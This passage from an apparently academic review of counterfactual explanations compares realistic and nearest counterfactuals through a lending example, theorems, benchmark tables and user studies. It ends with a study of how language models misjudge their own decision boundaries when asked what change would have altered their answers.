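| 50 | 10 | 30 | approve | no |
| 40 | 15 | 10 | refuse | no |

The extra 20 of income adds 20 points and the extra 5 of debt takes away 10. Without the new debt, an income of 50 would have been enough. Some interviewees in *Explanation Navigator* took the direction of a change as evidence of how the current value had affected the score. Someone who reasoned that way here would conclude that the applicant's debt was too low.

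The debt appears in the explanation because it rises with income in the data, not because the model rewards it. The data manifold shows which features go together among real people but contains no information about how the model uses each one. A method that follows the manifold will change a feature whenever the features correlated with it change.

Two other rules would make the same decisions as model A about real applicants. One approves incomes of at least 60 and ignores debt, and the other approves debts of at least 15 and ignores income. All three have the same realistic counterfactual, "income 60 and debt 15". Under straight-line distance, their unconstrained nearest counterfactuals differ, and each reveals something about its rule. Model A's is an income of 42 with a debt of 6, the income rule's is an income of 60 with debt unchanged, and the debt rule's is a debt of 15 with income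 unchanged.

The difference between the rules can matter even if no past applicant has broken the pattern, because people who receive an explanation may break it on purpose. An applicant who pays off half the debt moves to an income of 40 and a debt of 5, which model A approves and the other two rules refuse. To decide whether to pay it off, the applicant needs to know how the model treats cases outside the pattern.

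How badly the counterfactual misleads depends on how tightly the features are linked. If real debts ranged from 20% to 30% of income, the nearest realistic counterfactual would be an income of 50 with the debt still at 10, and the suggestion about debt would disappear. If the lowest debts were 22% of income, the nearest realistic counterfactual would be an income of about 54 with a debt of about 12.

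A demonstration by Pawelczyk and colleagues shows the same effect, although they present it as a success for their method, C-CHVAE. They generated three clusters of points with two features, x₁ and x₂, and used a classifier that depends only on whether x₂ is above 6. For points in the lower right cluster, methods that favour short explanations changed only x₂, which moved the points into an empty corner of the plot. C-CHVAE mostly returned points in well-populated regions. Since no data lie directly above that cluster, reaching such a region means changing x₁ too, although the classifier ignores it. A reader who used the realistic explanation to learn which features matter would therefore wrongly include x₁, while the unrealistic explanation would correctly point to x₂ alone.

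### When the model no longer affects the explanation

The three lending rules are an instance of a general result. Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier labels every real case correctly, its realistic counterfactuals do not depend on the classifier. Real cases of the desired class occur wherever that class has a density of at least δ. A perfect classifier already gives those points the desired label, so the condition f(x′) = y′ excludes none of them, and the search would return the same answer without the model.

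Real classifiers make mistakes, so Artelt and Hammer also prove a weaker version. It requires only that the classifier correctly label the original case and the nearest sufficiently typical case of the other class. All classifiers that meet these two conditions for a given case have the same realistic counterfactual for it.

Their digit experiment agrees with this. The linear classifier and the decision tree work very differently, and their unconstrained counterfactuals looked different. With the density limit, their counterfactual images were almost identical. This evidence comes from looking at example images, since the distances in the table were about as similar without the limit as with it. For wine, breast cancer and house prices, the distances still differed between the classifiers after the limit, so the conditions evidently failed for many cases. Lending data may be more like these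 datasets than like digits, because people with similar finances often differ in whether they repay.

The theorem gives a precise reason to doubt that realism helps readers understand a model. As a model gets better, its realistic counterfactuals increasingly describe the world it was fitted to and do less to distinguish it from other good models. But the theorem also supports the argument for robustness. If all sufficiently accurate models share a counterfactual, it depends little on any one of them and will remain valid when the lender replaces one such model with another.

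### Measuring whether a counterfactual reflects the model

Altmeyer and colleagues tried to measure the difference between realism and faithfulness. In their example with the altered nines, the classifier was an ordinary small network that was more than 90% accurate and had not been trained to resist adversarial examples. The REVISE method produced the most convincing seven.

To find out what the model has learned to associate with the desired class, the researchers generate examples from the classifier itself. The procedure starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the classifier's raw score for the desired class, adding a little noise at each step. They then calculate two averages:

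- **Implausibility** is the average distance from the counterfactual to real cases of the desired class.
- **Unfaithfulness** is the average distance from the counterfactual to the cases generated from the classifier.

Their own method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), minimises the sum

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty

The first two terms come from the 2017 formula. The energy is the negative of the model's raw score for the desired class, so lowering it moves the counterfactual towards inputs that the model strongly associates with that class. The last term uses conformal prediction, which returns every label that remains plausible for an input given the model's output, and penalises counterfactuals with several such labels. The method uses no second model, so its counterfactuals should look realistic only if the classifier has learned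 what real cases look like.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on Californian housing data with two kinds of classifier, an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
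| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, realism and faithfulness conflicted. REVISE cut implausibility by almost half compared with the basic method but reduced unfaithfulness by only 2%. ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by 9%, but its counterfactuals were much less realistic. Ordinary networks gave a similar result on a credit dataset, where REVISE reduced implausibility from 0.95 to 0.63 but unfaithfulness only from 4.10 to 4.09. For the joint energy models on the housing data, both REVISE and ECCCo improved on both measures, so realism and faithfulness are compatible when the model has learned the data well.

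The counterfactuals REVISE generated were almost equally implausible for both classifiers, scoring 0.58 and 0.59, so someone judging the classifiers by how plausible these counterfactuals looked could not have told which had learned the data better. With ECCCo, the scores were clearly different, at 1.94 and 0.69.

However, the gains in faithfulness are modest, and on handwritten digits they were tiny. For a simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 with ECCCo and 0.248 with REVISE, on a different scale based on image similarity. The test also favours ECCCo, because the method and the measure of unfaithfulness both use the classifier's energy. The measure does not work for decision trees because it requires gradients, which show how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Even a faithful counterfactual may not help a lay reader, since an image of noise could accurately represent what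 a network has learned about sevens and still be impossible to interpret.

### How a second model can hide a fault

In REVISE and C-CHVAE, the decoder determines which candidates the search can consider, and the classifier only accepts or rejects them. Suppose a digit classifier has learned to rely partly on a corner pixel that is black in every training image. Brightening that pixel would change the label from nine to seven, but a decoder trained on the same images is unlikely to brighten it. The search therefore continues until the strokes change enough to produce the new label. The user then sees a well-formed seven and concludes that the classifier recognises digits by their strokes. The image is a valid counterfactual, but it does not show the simpler change that would have exposed the fault.

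In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise methods that use separate encoders and image generators for neglecting the classifier's own features and boundaries. Their alternative, Mirror-CFE, starts from the features that the classifier computes just before its final decision. It treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror and moves the image's features straight across it. The two classes are equally likely halfway along this path, and their probabilities have swapped by the end. A generator turns points along the path into images, so the user sees a gradual transition rather than one altered picture.

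This prevents a second model from choosing the destination, but a trained generator still has to draw the result. When Chowdhury and colleagues rewarded the generator for staying close to the original image, it began to add invisible noise that changed the label. They replaced this reward with one for preserving relative distances between images, and also trained the generator to produce realistic pictures. The path is therefore faithful to the classifier's features, but the picture still depends partly on what the generator has learned to draw.

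### Realistic images that still misrepresent the classifier

A realistic image can still be adversarial. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that classifiers also have local quirks along the data manifold. Because of such a quirk, a slight, realistic change to a face might alter a "smiling" label even if the change has nothing to do with how the classifier usually recognises smiles.

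To detect these cases, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random starting point. If a counterfactual changed the output of the original but not of the imitation, they counted it as adversarial. They tested three existing methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, all of which use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the results realistic. For a classifier that recognises smiles, between 78% and 98% of the successful counterfactuals also worked on the imitation. The researchers then trained a classifier on photographs to which they had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling. The share that also worked on the imitation fell to 56% for ACE, 12% for DiME and 15% for FastDiME.

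Another test used artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of the square but had learned to rely on the background. The researchers measured whether counterfactuals changed the background as often as its importance warranted, with 100 as the ideal score. ACE scored 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. These methods mostly altered the less important feature, so a user would probably have concluded that the classifier was working as intended. The scores cover only successful counterfactuals, which were rare in this test. They were rarest for ACE, which succeeded for about 3% of images.

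The same paper also provides evidence that realism did a great deal to prevent adversarial counterfactuals in its tests, though it was not sufficient by itself. The researchers' method, SCE, combines a diffusion model with a smoothed copy of the classifier that lacks many of the original's local quirks. On the images of squares, 96% of SCE's counterfactuals also worked on the imitation, but only 41% did when the researchers removed the diffusion model.

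In October 2026, two of these four researchers and new co-authors published a stricter account, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026). It sets three conditions for a counterfactual to represent a classifier properly. The counterfactual must be a realistic image, the classifier must also give the new label to very similar realistic images, and the change must run in the direction that matters most to the classifier's local decision. Under this definition, an unrealistic counterfactual can never be faithful. Altmeyer and colleagues allow that it can be, because the most faithful counterfactual for a badly trained model may resemble no real case.

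The later paper also weakens the earlier evidence, because Bender and colleagues now warn that some meaningless patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data, including the imitation. On a task about hair colour, 96.5% of SCE's counterfactuals worked on the imitation. But in a random selection of faces, SCE often changed the label by adding masks and textures, so that the images no longer looked like real faces. A high score on the 2025 test therefore does not prove that a counterfactual shows something meaningful.

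The researchers give more weight to a practical measure, which is how much of a classifier's remaining error disappears after retraining. A program acting as a teacher identifies counterfactuals that changed only an irrelevant feature and adds them to the training data with their original labels. The researchers then retrain the classifier. On the hair-colour task, their new method, DiDAE, removed 35.5% of the error on average, compared with 23.4% in a single run of SCE. On the artificial squares, SCE did better, removing 90.6% against DiDAE's 77.0%. This shows that counterfactuals can help developers repair a model if the teacher has information about which features should matter. Lay users usually lack that information, and the researchers say that a blinded study with people is still to come.

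DiDAE changes one component of the image at a time, and it uncovered a fault that a user could understand. A classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view down a railway track. Some counterfactuals showed a track with no car, which the classifier labelled a freight car. An empty track is a realistic image, so keeping counterfactuals realistic need not hide a model's odd behaviour if the method examines the model's features separately.

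### Equally accurate models with different counterfactuals

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* that equally accurate models can differ in other respects, even if realistic counterfactuals converge for accurate models. They used existing networks to turn images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and trained a simple linear classifier on each set. They then searched for a change in the embedding that would alter the label, with fixed limits on the size of the change and the number of search steps.

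Two classifiers of handwritten digits differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the search succeeded 65 percentage points more often for one than for the other. Part of this gap could come from the embeddings, because a limit of the same size may be loose for one network and strict for another. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the embeddings fixed and retraining only the linear classifier, each time from a different random start. For film reviews represented by the language model BERT, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places while the success rate varied by up to 33 percentage points. For one classifier of chest X-rays, the success rate varied by only 6 percentage points.

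Gemou and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to where the boundary lies relative to the data. If there is a gap between two classes, a classifier can place its boundary anywhere in the gap and be equally accurate. A nearest counterfactual shows where that boundary is, whereas a method restricted to typical cases picks one on the far side of the gap and returns the same answer wherever the boundary lies. The variation therefore reflects a real difference between the models, even though it looks like noise when the goal is to give stable advice.

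However, the applicant would struggle to benefit from this information. One version of a lender's model might produce a counterfactual with a small change, while another version trained on the same data might produce none the applicant could achieve. Neither result would show which parts of the explanation came from lending experience and which came from chance in training. The study also covers only linear classifiers on fixed embeddings, and a change in an embedding may not correspond to any sensible image or text.

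### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Realism and faithfulness conflict mainly when a model has learned the data badly, so another option is to train the model differently. *Counterfactual Training* describes a procedure that generates counterfactuals while the model is still learning and, at each stage, compares them with real cases of the desired class. The algorithm adjusts the model to associate the real cases more strongly with that class and the counterfactuals less strongly. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two adjustments balance out. The algorithm also saves early versions of the counterfactuals, before they have changed much, and trains the model to keep giving them their original label. This makes the model harder to fool with adversarial examples.

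Altmeyer and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary training on nine datasets. The average distance between counterfactuals and real cases fell by 59% on one artificial dataset, but by only about 10% on three real datasets about housing and credit. It did not change significantly on a fourth real dataset, of census records. Improvements on these four real datasets were larger, at 25% to 63%, on a second measure, which compares the whole collection of counterfactuals with the real cases. The procedure worked best with counterfactuals from ECCCo. The researchers had not expected a model to learn much from REVISE, because its counterfactuals depend heavily on the quality of the second model.

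The training can also make a model rely less on features that people cannot change. If the developer marks age as fixed, the algorithm stops penalising counterfactuals for having an unusual age, which encourages the model to use other features. The researchers prove that this lowers the fixed feature's relative influence in linear classifiers, assuming that features vary independently within each class. In tests with age fixed, the changes needed for a better decision became 66% smaller on one credit dataset but 18% larger on another. On the first dataset, the model's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, so the shorter counterfactuals did not show that age had become less important.

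If the procedure works, developers no longer have to choose between a counterfactual that resembles real people and one that reflects the model. But it does not separate features that always occur together. If a lender trained a model this way on applicants whose debts were always a quarter of their income, it would reward the model for counterfactuals that follow the same pattern. Our applicant would still see a counterfactual with both a higher income and a higher debt, though it would now be faithful to the model as well as realistic.

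## Experiments comparing realistic and nearest counterfactuals with people

Few researchers have shown people both nearest and realistic counterfactuals, and most who have asked only which explanations participants liked or found realistic. Kuhl and colleagues also measured how well participants performed with each kind and what they believed about the model afterwards.

### Nearest and realistic advice in the alien game

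The experiment used the alien-feeding web game, with 12 rounds and up to six leaves from each of the five plants. The researchers had trained the game's decision tree on data that followed a hidden rule. The pack's growth rate rose in proportion to the amount of plant 2, but only if the aliens also got one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

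Players in the nearest group saw the smallest change to their choice that would have led to a better result. Players in the realistic group also saw a better choice close to their own, but it had to be a combination that occurred in the tree's training data. Suppose a player fed the aliens three leaves each of plants 2 and 4, which is one leaf too many of plant 4, so plant 2 does no good. The nearest counterfactual could remove one leaf of plant 4. If the training data did not contain that combination, the realistic counterfactual would have to differ in other ways too, perhaps by adding a leaf of plant 1.

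Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned half to each group. They excluded 26 who showed signs of inattention, such as choosing very quickly or giving uniform survey answers, which left 40 players in the nearest group and 34 in the realistic group. The researchers expected the realistic group to do better because repeatedly seeing typical combinations might help players understand the data.

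Instead, the nearest group did better, and the difference emerged as the game went on (interaction between group and round: F(11, 792) = 2.119, p = .017, partial η² = .029). In the last two rounds, the nearest group's packs were larger by 0.69 standard deviations (round 11) and 1.10 (round 12). Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .112).

The evidence is weaker than the figure for round 12 suggests. The interaction accounts for only about 3% of the variation that remains after allowing for the other effects, and Kuhl and colleagues say the result needs confirming in a larger study. Comparing the groups in twelve separate rounds also makes a false positive more likely. The p-value for round 11 (.012) does not appear to be corrected for this, although the one for round 12 (below .001) is low enough to remain significant after a correction.

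After the game, players said which plants had been relevant and which irrelevant. Someone guessing at random would classify 2.5 of the five plants correctly on average.

| Question | Nearest group | Realistic group | Difference between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which plants were relevant? | 2.85 right (p = .331 against chance) | 3.21 right (p = .005 against chance) | p = .255 |
| Which plants were irrelevant? | 3.13 right (p = .002 against chance) | 3.18 right (p = .020 against chance) | p = .643 |

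Only the realistic group beat chance at naming the relevant plants, although the nearest group did better in the game. This does not establish that realistic counterfactuals taught players more about the model, because the difference between the groups' answers was not significant. With so few players, the realistic group's true advantage could be almost one plant, or there could be none. But the nearest group was not detectably better at naming the plants that produced its better results in the game.

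Most players in both groups agreed that the feedback was helpful and that they could use it. Despite the difference in performance, the groups also did not differ significantly on either rating (p = .968 and p = .513).

### The limits of an invented world

The researchers created the gap between nearest and realistic counterfactuals artificially. Their full dataset contained every combination of leaves 100 times, but they trained the tree on only one row in every 300, so at least two thirds of the combinations were missing. In lending data, a combination may be missing because no such applicant exists, whereas here the researchers had simply left it out. Unless they chose the rows systematically, the remaining data contained no pattern of plants that usually go together, so the realistic counterfactuals were further from the player's choice without being any more natural. The experiment is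 therefore a fair test of the disadvantages of larger changes for the reader, but a poor test of the possible benefits of realism.

Players could also change any plant without affecting the others. Kuhl and colleagues point out that a bank's customers cannot change their circumstances this freely, since nobody can become younger and a higher income also affects savings. The game therefore could not test the most common argument for realistic counterfactuals, which is that people can follow them.

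Memory may explain part of the nearest group's advantage. The counterfactuals appeared on a separate feedback page, while the page for choosing leaves displayed the player's previous choice. Players in the nearest group could look at that choice and recall a small correction to it, but those in the realistic group might have had to remember a largely new combination.

### Two meanings of plausibility

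Another explanation, Kuhl and colleagues suggest, is that people judge plausibility differently from how algorithms measure it. The algorithm counted a combination as plausible if it occurred in the training data. But in some psychological experiments, people found an imagined alternative more plausible the more it resembled what had actually happened. The philosopher David Lewis similarly held that a counterfactual statement invites a comparison with possible worlds that differ as little as possible from the real one. By this standard, the nearest counterfactuals were the more plausible ones. People can also judge plausibility by how likely something is, but the players knew nothing about alien diets, so every combination was equally likely to them.

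The experiment did not test this idea, because the survey had no question about how plausible the counterfactuals seemed. Kuhl and colleagues also consider that a near miss may have motivated players to improve, or that larger changes may have been harder to take in.

A "plausible" counterfactual can mean one that is likely under the training data or one that makes only a small change, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) uses the first meaning. In its example, a viewer who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars asks why a service recommends *Kill Bill*. The paper describes a counterfactual with a three-star rating as more plausible than one with a single star. Three stars is also the smaller change, so the example fits both meanings. In tests on Amazon book reviews, however, likelier counterfactuals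 required larger changes. The nearest counterfactuals removed an average of 1.08 reviews from a user's history, but the average rose to 2.60 when each counterfactual had to be at least as likely as the median user's history.

People do not seem to favour the smallest change when the subject is familiar. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. For each image, the students learned the network's label and the correct one, then drew or erased pixels so that the network would classify it correctly. The researchers asked half of the students to make the smallest changes possible. They then averaged the edited versions of each image and compared the result with counterfactuals generated by four methods.

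The students, including those trying to change as little as possible, changed more of the image than three of the four methods did. The exception was REVISE, which uses a second model to produce realistic images. The students' images were also closer to typical examples of the correct digit than any method's were. The network's average confidence in its new label was 0.94 for the students' images, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the methods' images. In a pilot with five other participants, people corrected a sketch of a helicopter labelled "mushroom" by adding rotor blades, while the methods altered a few pixels.

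These results are compatible with those from the alien game, since people already know what a five looks like but have no prior knowledge of what aliens eat. However, the study design favoured typical images. A person who wants a program to recognise a five will naturally draw a clearer one, and averaging many drawings removes individual quirks.

A more serious problem with using such drawings as a standard for counterfactual explanations is that the students used their knowledge of digits, not of how the network decides. They would draw better sevens even if the network relied on a stray corner pixel, so an algorithm that imitated them would hide that fault.

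### Ratings of realism

Methods that keep counterfactuals close to real data make them look more realistic to people. In *Capturing Users' Reality* (2021), Förster, Hühn and colleagues trained a neural network to assign houses for sale in Germany to one of eight price ranges. They created counterfactual houses with two methods. One searched for small changes, following Wachter and colleagues, and the other also favoured combinations of features that were common in the data. In an online survey, 46 students rated these counterfactual houses, real houses and houses with randomly combined features on scales from 0 to 3.

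| Houses | Realism | Typicality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic counterfactuals | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Nearest counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Random combinations | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The students rated the realistic counterfactuals significantly higher than the nearest ones on both scales, and about as realistic as real houses. The differences were modest. Real houses scored only 1.70, so the students were evidently not very sure what a real house looks like in a table of features.

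Participants also compared original houses with their counterfactuals and said how much they agreed that the two differed in exactly the variables that explained the difference in price. Agreement was higher for the realistic counterfactual in 63% of pairs, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Förster and colleagues count this result in favour of their method.

It could also be an early sign of a false belief. The realistic counterfactuals changed a median of six features, and the nearest ones changed three. If three changes are enough to move a house into another price range, a reader who thinks all six explain the difference is including features the network did not need. In one published example, the realistic counterfactual raised the price range by enlarging the living space from 163 to 170 square metres, replacing the heating, improving the condition of the house and adding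 two parking spaces. A reader cannot tell which of these changes affected the network's output and which only made the house more typical. But the statement was about prices, not the network, and the students may have been right about the housing market.

### Preferences

In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) showed 135 people explanations for someone called Charlie, whom a neural network had predicted either to earn less than $50,000 a year or to fail a course. One explanation came from the method of Wachter and colleagues. The other came from CARE, a more realistic method that keeps counterfactuals near real cases, changes related features together and respects limits on what a person can change. In the final question, 113 participants preferred CARE and 22 preferred the older method.

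This does not show that people value realism itself, because the explanations differed in other ways. CARE offered five suggestions, while the older method offered one, and everyone saw the CARE explanation first. In the income scenario, CARE's detailed ratings were significantly different only for the number and variety of suggestions. Offering five suggestions would be expected to improve those ratings whether or not the suggestions were realistic. Participants did not find CARE's suggestions significantly easier to act on or more sensible. In the course scenario, however, CARE did significantly better on all of these ratings.

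Spreitzer and colleagues think the contrast may have arisen partly because the older method often changed only Charlie's age. For income it made Charlie older, which happens without effort, but for the course it made Charlie younger, which is impossible. CARE could not make Charlie younger because the researchers had specified that age could only increase.

Participants had good reason to mark down "be younger", because no one can act on it. But it may have been the most important information they saw about the network, because it showed that a student's age could decide whether the network predicted a pass. The law-school demonstration by Wachter and colleagues showed the influence of race in the same way. Banning impossible changes makes explanations more practical, but it can remove evidence that a model relies on something it should not.

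After each explanation, the study also asked participants which attributes they considered most important for changing the network's output. The researchers compared these answers with the participants' earlier expectations, because they considered it a merit for an explanation to agree with prior beliefs. Agreement was higher for CARE, but not significantly. The researchers did not compare the answers with the attributes that mattered most to the network, which would have shown whether either kind of explanation misled people.

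*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) studies realism in a more personal sense, as what an individual considers feasible. In a pilot, 20 online workers imagined that a lender had refused them credit. In each of 20 scenarios, they chose between two ways to get approval, and they picked the nearer counterfactual in 63.81% of cases.

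That percentage measures agreement between distance and preference only for pairs the researchers deliberately chose so that ordinary distance favoured one option and a weighted distance favoured the other. The weights reflected the researchers' own view of how hard each feature is to change. Random choices would have matched either measure half the time, so ordinary distance predicted preferences moderately well in these difficult cases, while the weighted distance did worse than chance, at 36.29%. Participants disagreed widely about which changes were hard. For example, one would rather change employers than borrow less.

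In a larger study, 41 people took part in two interviews. The researchers used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how difficult each person found each kind of change. In the second interview, people chose the option that fitted these estimates 80.2% of the time. They also had limits beyond which they rejected a suggestion altogether. One participant would not consider a credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

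Closeness to the data therefore can't replace asking people about their circumstances. But the study measured which advice people would follow, and someone who picks the easier of two ways to get a loan may still misunderstand how the lender decides.

### Whether standard metrics track people's judgements

Developers usually evaluate counterfactuals with computed metrics, assuming that better scores mean better explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), using 167 online participants and 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals explained models' predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Participants rated the counterfactuals on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, level of detail and overall quality. Each counterfactual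 received about 24 sets of ratings.

The researchers compared a combined rating with seven metrics, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original case and the distance from the training data. Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the metrics had almost no correlation with the ratings (below 0.1 in either direction). The seventh, the trust score, measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounted for only about 9% of their variation. The direction of this link is uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not say whether the researchers reversed the numbers.

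The correlations also varied between datasets. The diversity of the changed features correlated with ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation. Even when statistical models combined the metrics, the best type of model predicted ratings less accurately, on average, than guessing the mean.

Some of these correlations may be stronger than they appeared. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, which is designed to produce counterfactuals close to both the original case and typical cases of the new class, so they may not have differed enough in realism for people to notice.

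People's approval of an explanation may not show whether it misleads them. Their ratings had almost no overall correlation with six of the metrics, including "completeness", the extent to which a counterfactual changed the features that contributed most to the model's prediction. The five ratings also rose and fell together, and a single factor accounted for 74% of their variation. People who liked an explanation tended to call it plausible, understandable and sufficiently detailed as well, so a high score for understandability may be little more than a sign of general approval.

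### What is known about realism and false beliefs

A realistic explanation can satisfy readers because it agrees with what they already believe, but this doesn't help them understand a model that works differently. For example, people would probably give a high rating to the earlier advice to have an income of 60 and a debt of 15, because it describes a typical successful borrower.

Realistic counterfactuals may even encourage readers to apply an explanation too widely. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), people tend to generalise from a counterfactual about one case to other, possibly unrelated cases, and may become overconfident as a result. A counterfactual that looks like an ordinary customer seems more likely to lead to this than one that looks like a glitch, although none of these studies tested that.

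Xuan and colleagues used FACE, which generates realistic counterfactuals, yet most participants failed to recognise that they could not infer feature importance from these explanations. Realism was therefore not enough to prevent over-interpretation. It is unknown whether realism made over-interpretation more or less common, because no group saw unrealistic counterfactuals.

No published experiment appears to have varied the realism of counterfactuals and directly tested for the false beliefs a single explanation might create, such as the belief that the changed feature matters most or that no other change would work. The questions about plants in the alien game come closest, since a wrong answer indicates a false belief about which features the model uses. But players answered them after 12 rounds of trial and error, so their beliefs came from the game as well as from the counterfactuals.

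A direct test could use the lender whose applicants all owe a quarter of their income. One group would read the nearest counterfactual, an income of 42 with a debt of 6, and another would read the realistic one, an income of 60 with a debt of 15. A third would receive no explanation. Participants would answer whether more debt "helps" or "harms" an application, or "cannot tell", and the researchers would score the answers against the lender's rule.

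Such a test would need many more people than the alien game had. The realistic group's lead in naming relevant plants was about 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

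## Tests of counterfactuals that language models give about themselves

A search algorithm runs the model on a changed input before presenting that input as a counterfactual. When someone asks a chatbot what would have changed its answer, the language model behind it usually writes a reply without this check, so the reply may be wrong about what the model would have done. If a language model had made the lending decision, it could write "with an income of 45 I would have approved you" and still refuse the same applicant at 45.

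When a language model says what change to the input would have changed its answer, researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To check one, a user can enter the changed details in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the result. This test shows whether the counterfactual is valid, but not whether a smaller change would also have worked.

### A test with a known decision boundary

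To find out whether a change is the smallest possible, researchers need the model's output for every closer input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, chose tasks with so few possible inputs that they could try them all:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
- **House prices:** does a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
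- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have the disease? (1,936 combinations)

It did not matter whether the models were right about real people and houses, because the explanations concerned the models' own decisions.

The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first gave a prediction for every combination. The researchers then asked it to revise the data so that its answer would be the opposite. In one version of the request they allowed any change, and in the other they asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision and explained how they would measure its size. They then looked up the model's earlier prediction for the revised data.

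Their distance measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results, so the largest possible distance is 1. If x is the original input, x′ the model's counterfactual and x* the nearest valid one, then

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

This average covers only valid counterfactuals. An "exact match" is a counterfactual that is as close as x*. Averaged across the seven models, the results were:

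| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When any change to the data was allowed, the models nearly always changed their own prediction, but they altered the data far more than necessary. When they tried to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little to alter the prediction. The small excess distances in those rows overstate how well the models did, because a small change succeeds mainly when the original case was already close to the decision boundary. No model found a nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any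 task.

### What a user would wrongly conclude

When o3 had to revise a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This was valid, as were all of o3's counterfactuals when it didn't have to keep the change small. But the owner of a smaller house would learn only that o3 predicts a high price for a very large one. The owner might conclude that their house needs much more of everything, even if one more bathroom would have been enough. On the house-price task, o3 overshot the smallest sufficient change by 0.42 on average, which is roughly equivalent to adding 4,000 square feet, two bedrooms, a bathroom and a floor beyond what was needed.

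A high rate of valid counterfactuals is poor evidence that a model can identify its own decision boundary. For example, a model asked how a house would have to differ to be classed as expensive could describe the same mansion every time, and every answer would be valid.

The larger DeepSeek-R1 model appears to have made the opposite mistake about a house of 10,000 square feet that it had priced above $1.5 million. Looking for the smallest change that would reverse its prediction, it predicted that removing 500 square feet would be enough. The paper does not report the model's actual prediction for the smaller house, but only 23% of its counterfactuals in this version of the test were valid. A user who believed the model would conclude that the original house was barely over the limit, which would be false if the prediction stayed the same at 9,500 square feet.

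If a language model that decided loan applications like model A wrongly told our applicant that "an income of 42 would have been enough", the applicant could get a raise to that amount, apply again and be refused with a score of 22.

### Why the models miss the boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3's invalid counterfactuals could be explained by the lack of a stable decision boundary, since a language model can answer differently when the wording changes. They gave the model the income question in 50 wordings. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 wordings.

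Another possibility is that the models could not calculate the distances. In 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they had to pick which of four houses was nearest to a given one. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were right at least 98% of the time. The other four scored between 58% and 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor arithmetic may have contributed to those four models' failures, but it can't explain o3's. That model got every question right, yet only 32% to 50% of its smallest-change counterfactuals were valid, depending on the task.

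The researchers suggest that the models fail because they do not try to predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 randomly selected examples of the larger DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning about house prices. The model compared candidate changes competently but never tried to predict its own answer for the revised house. It relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and sometimes referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model.

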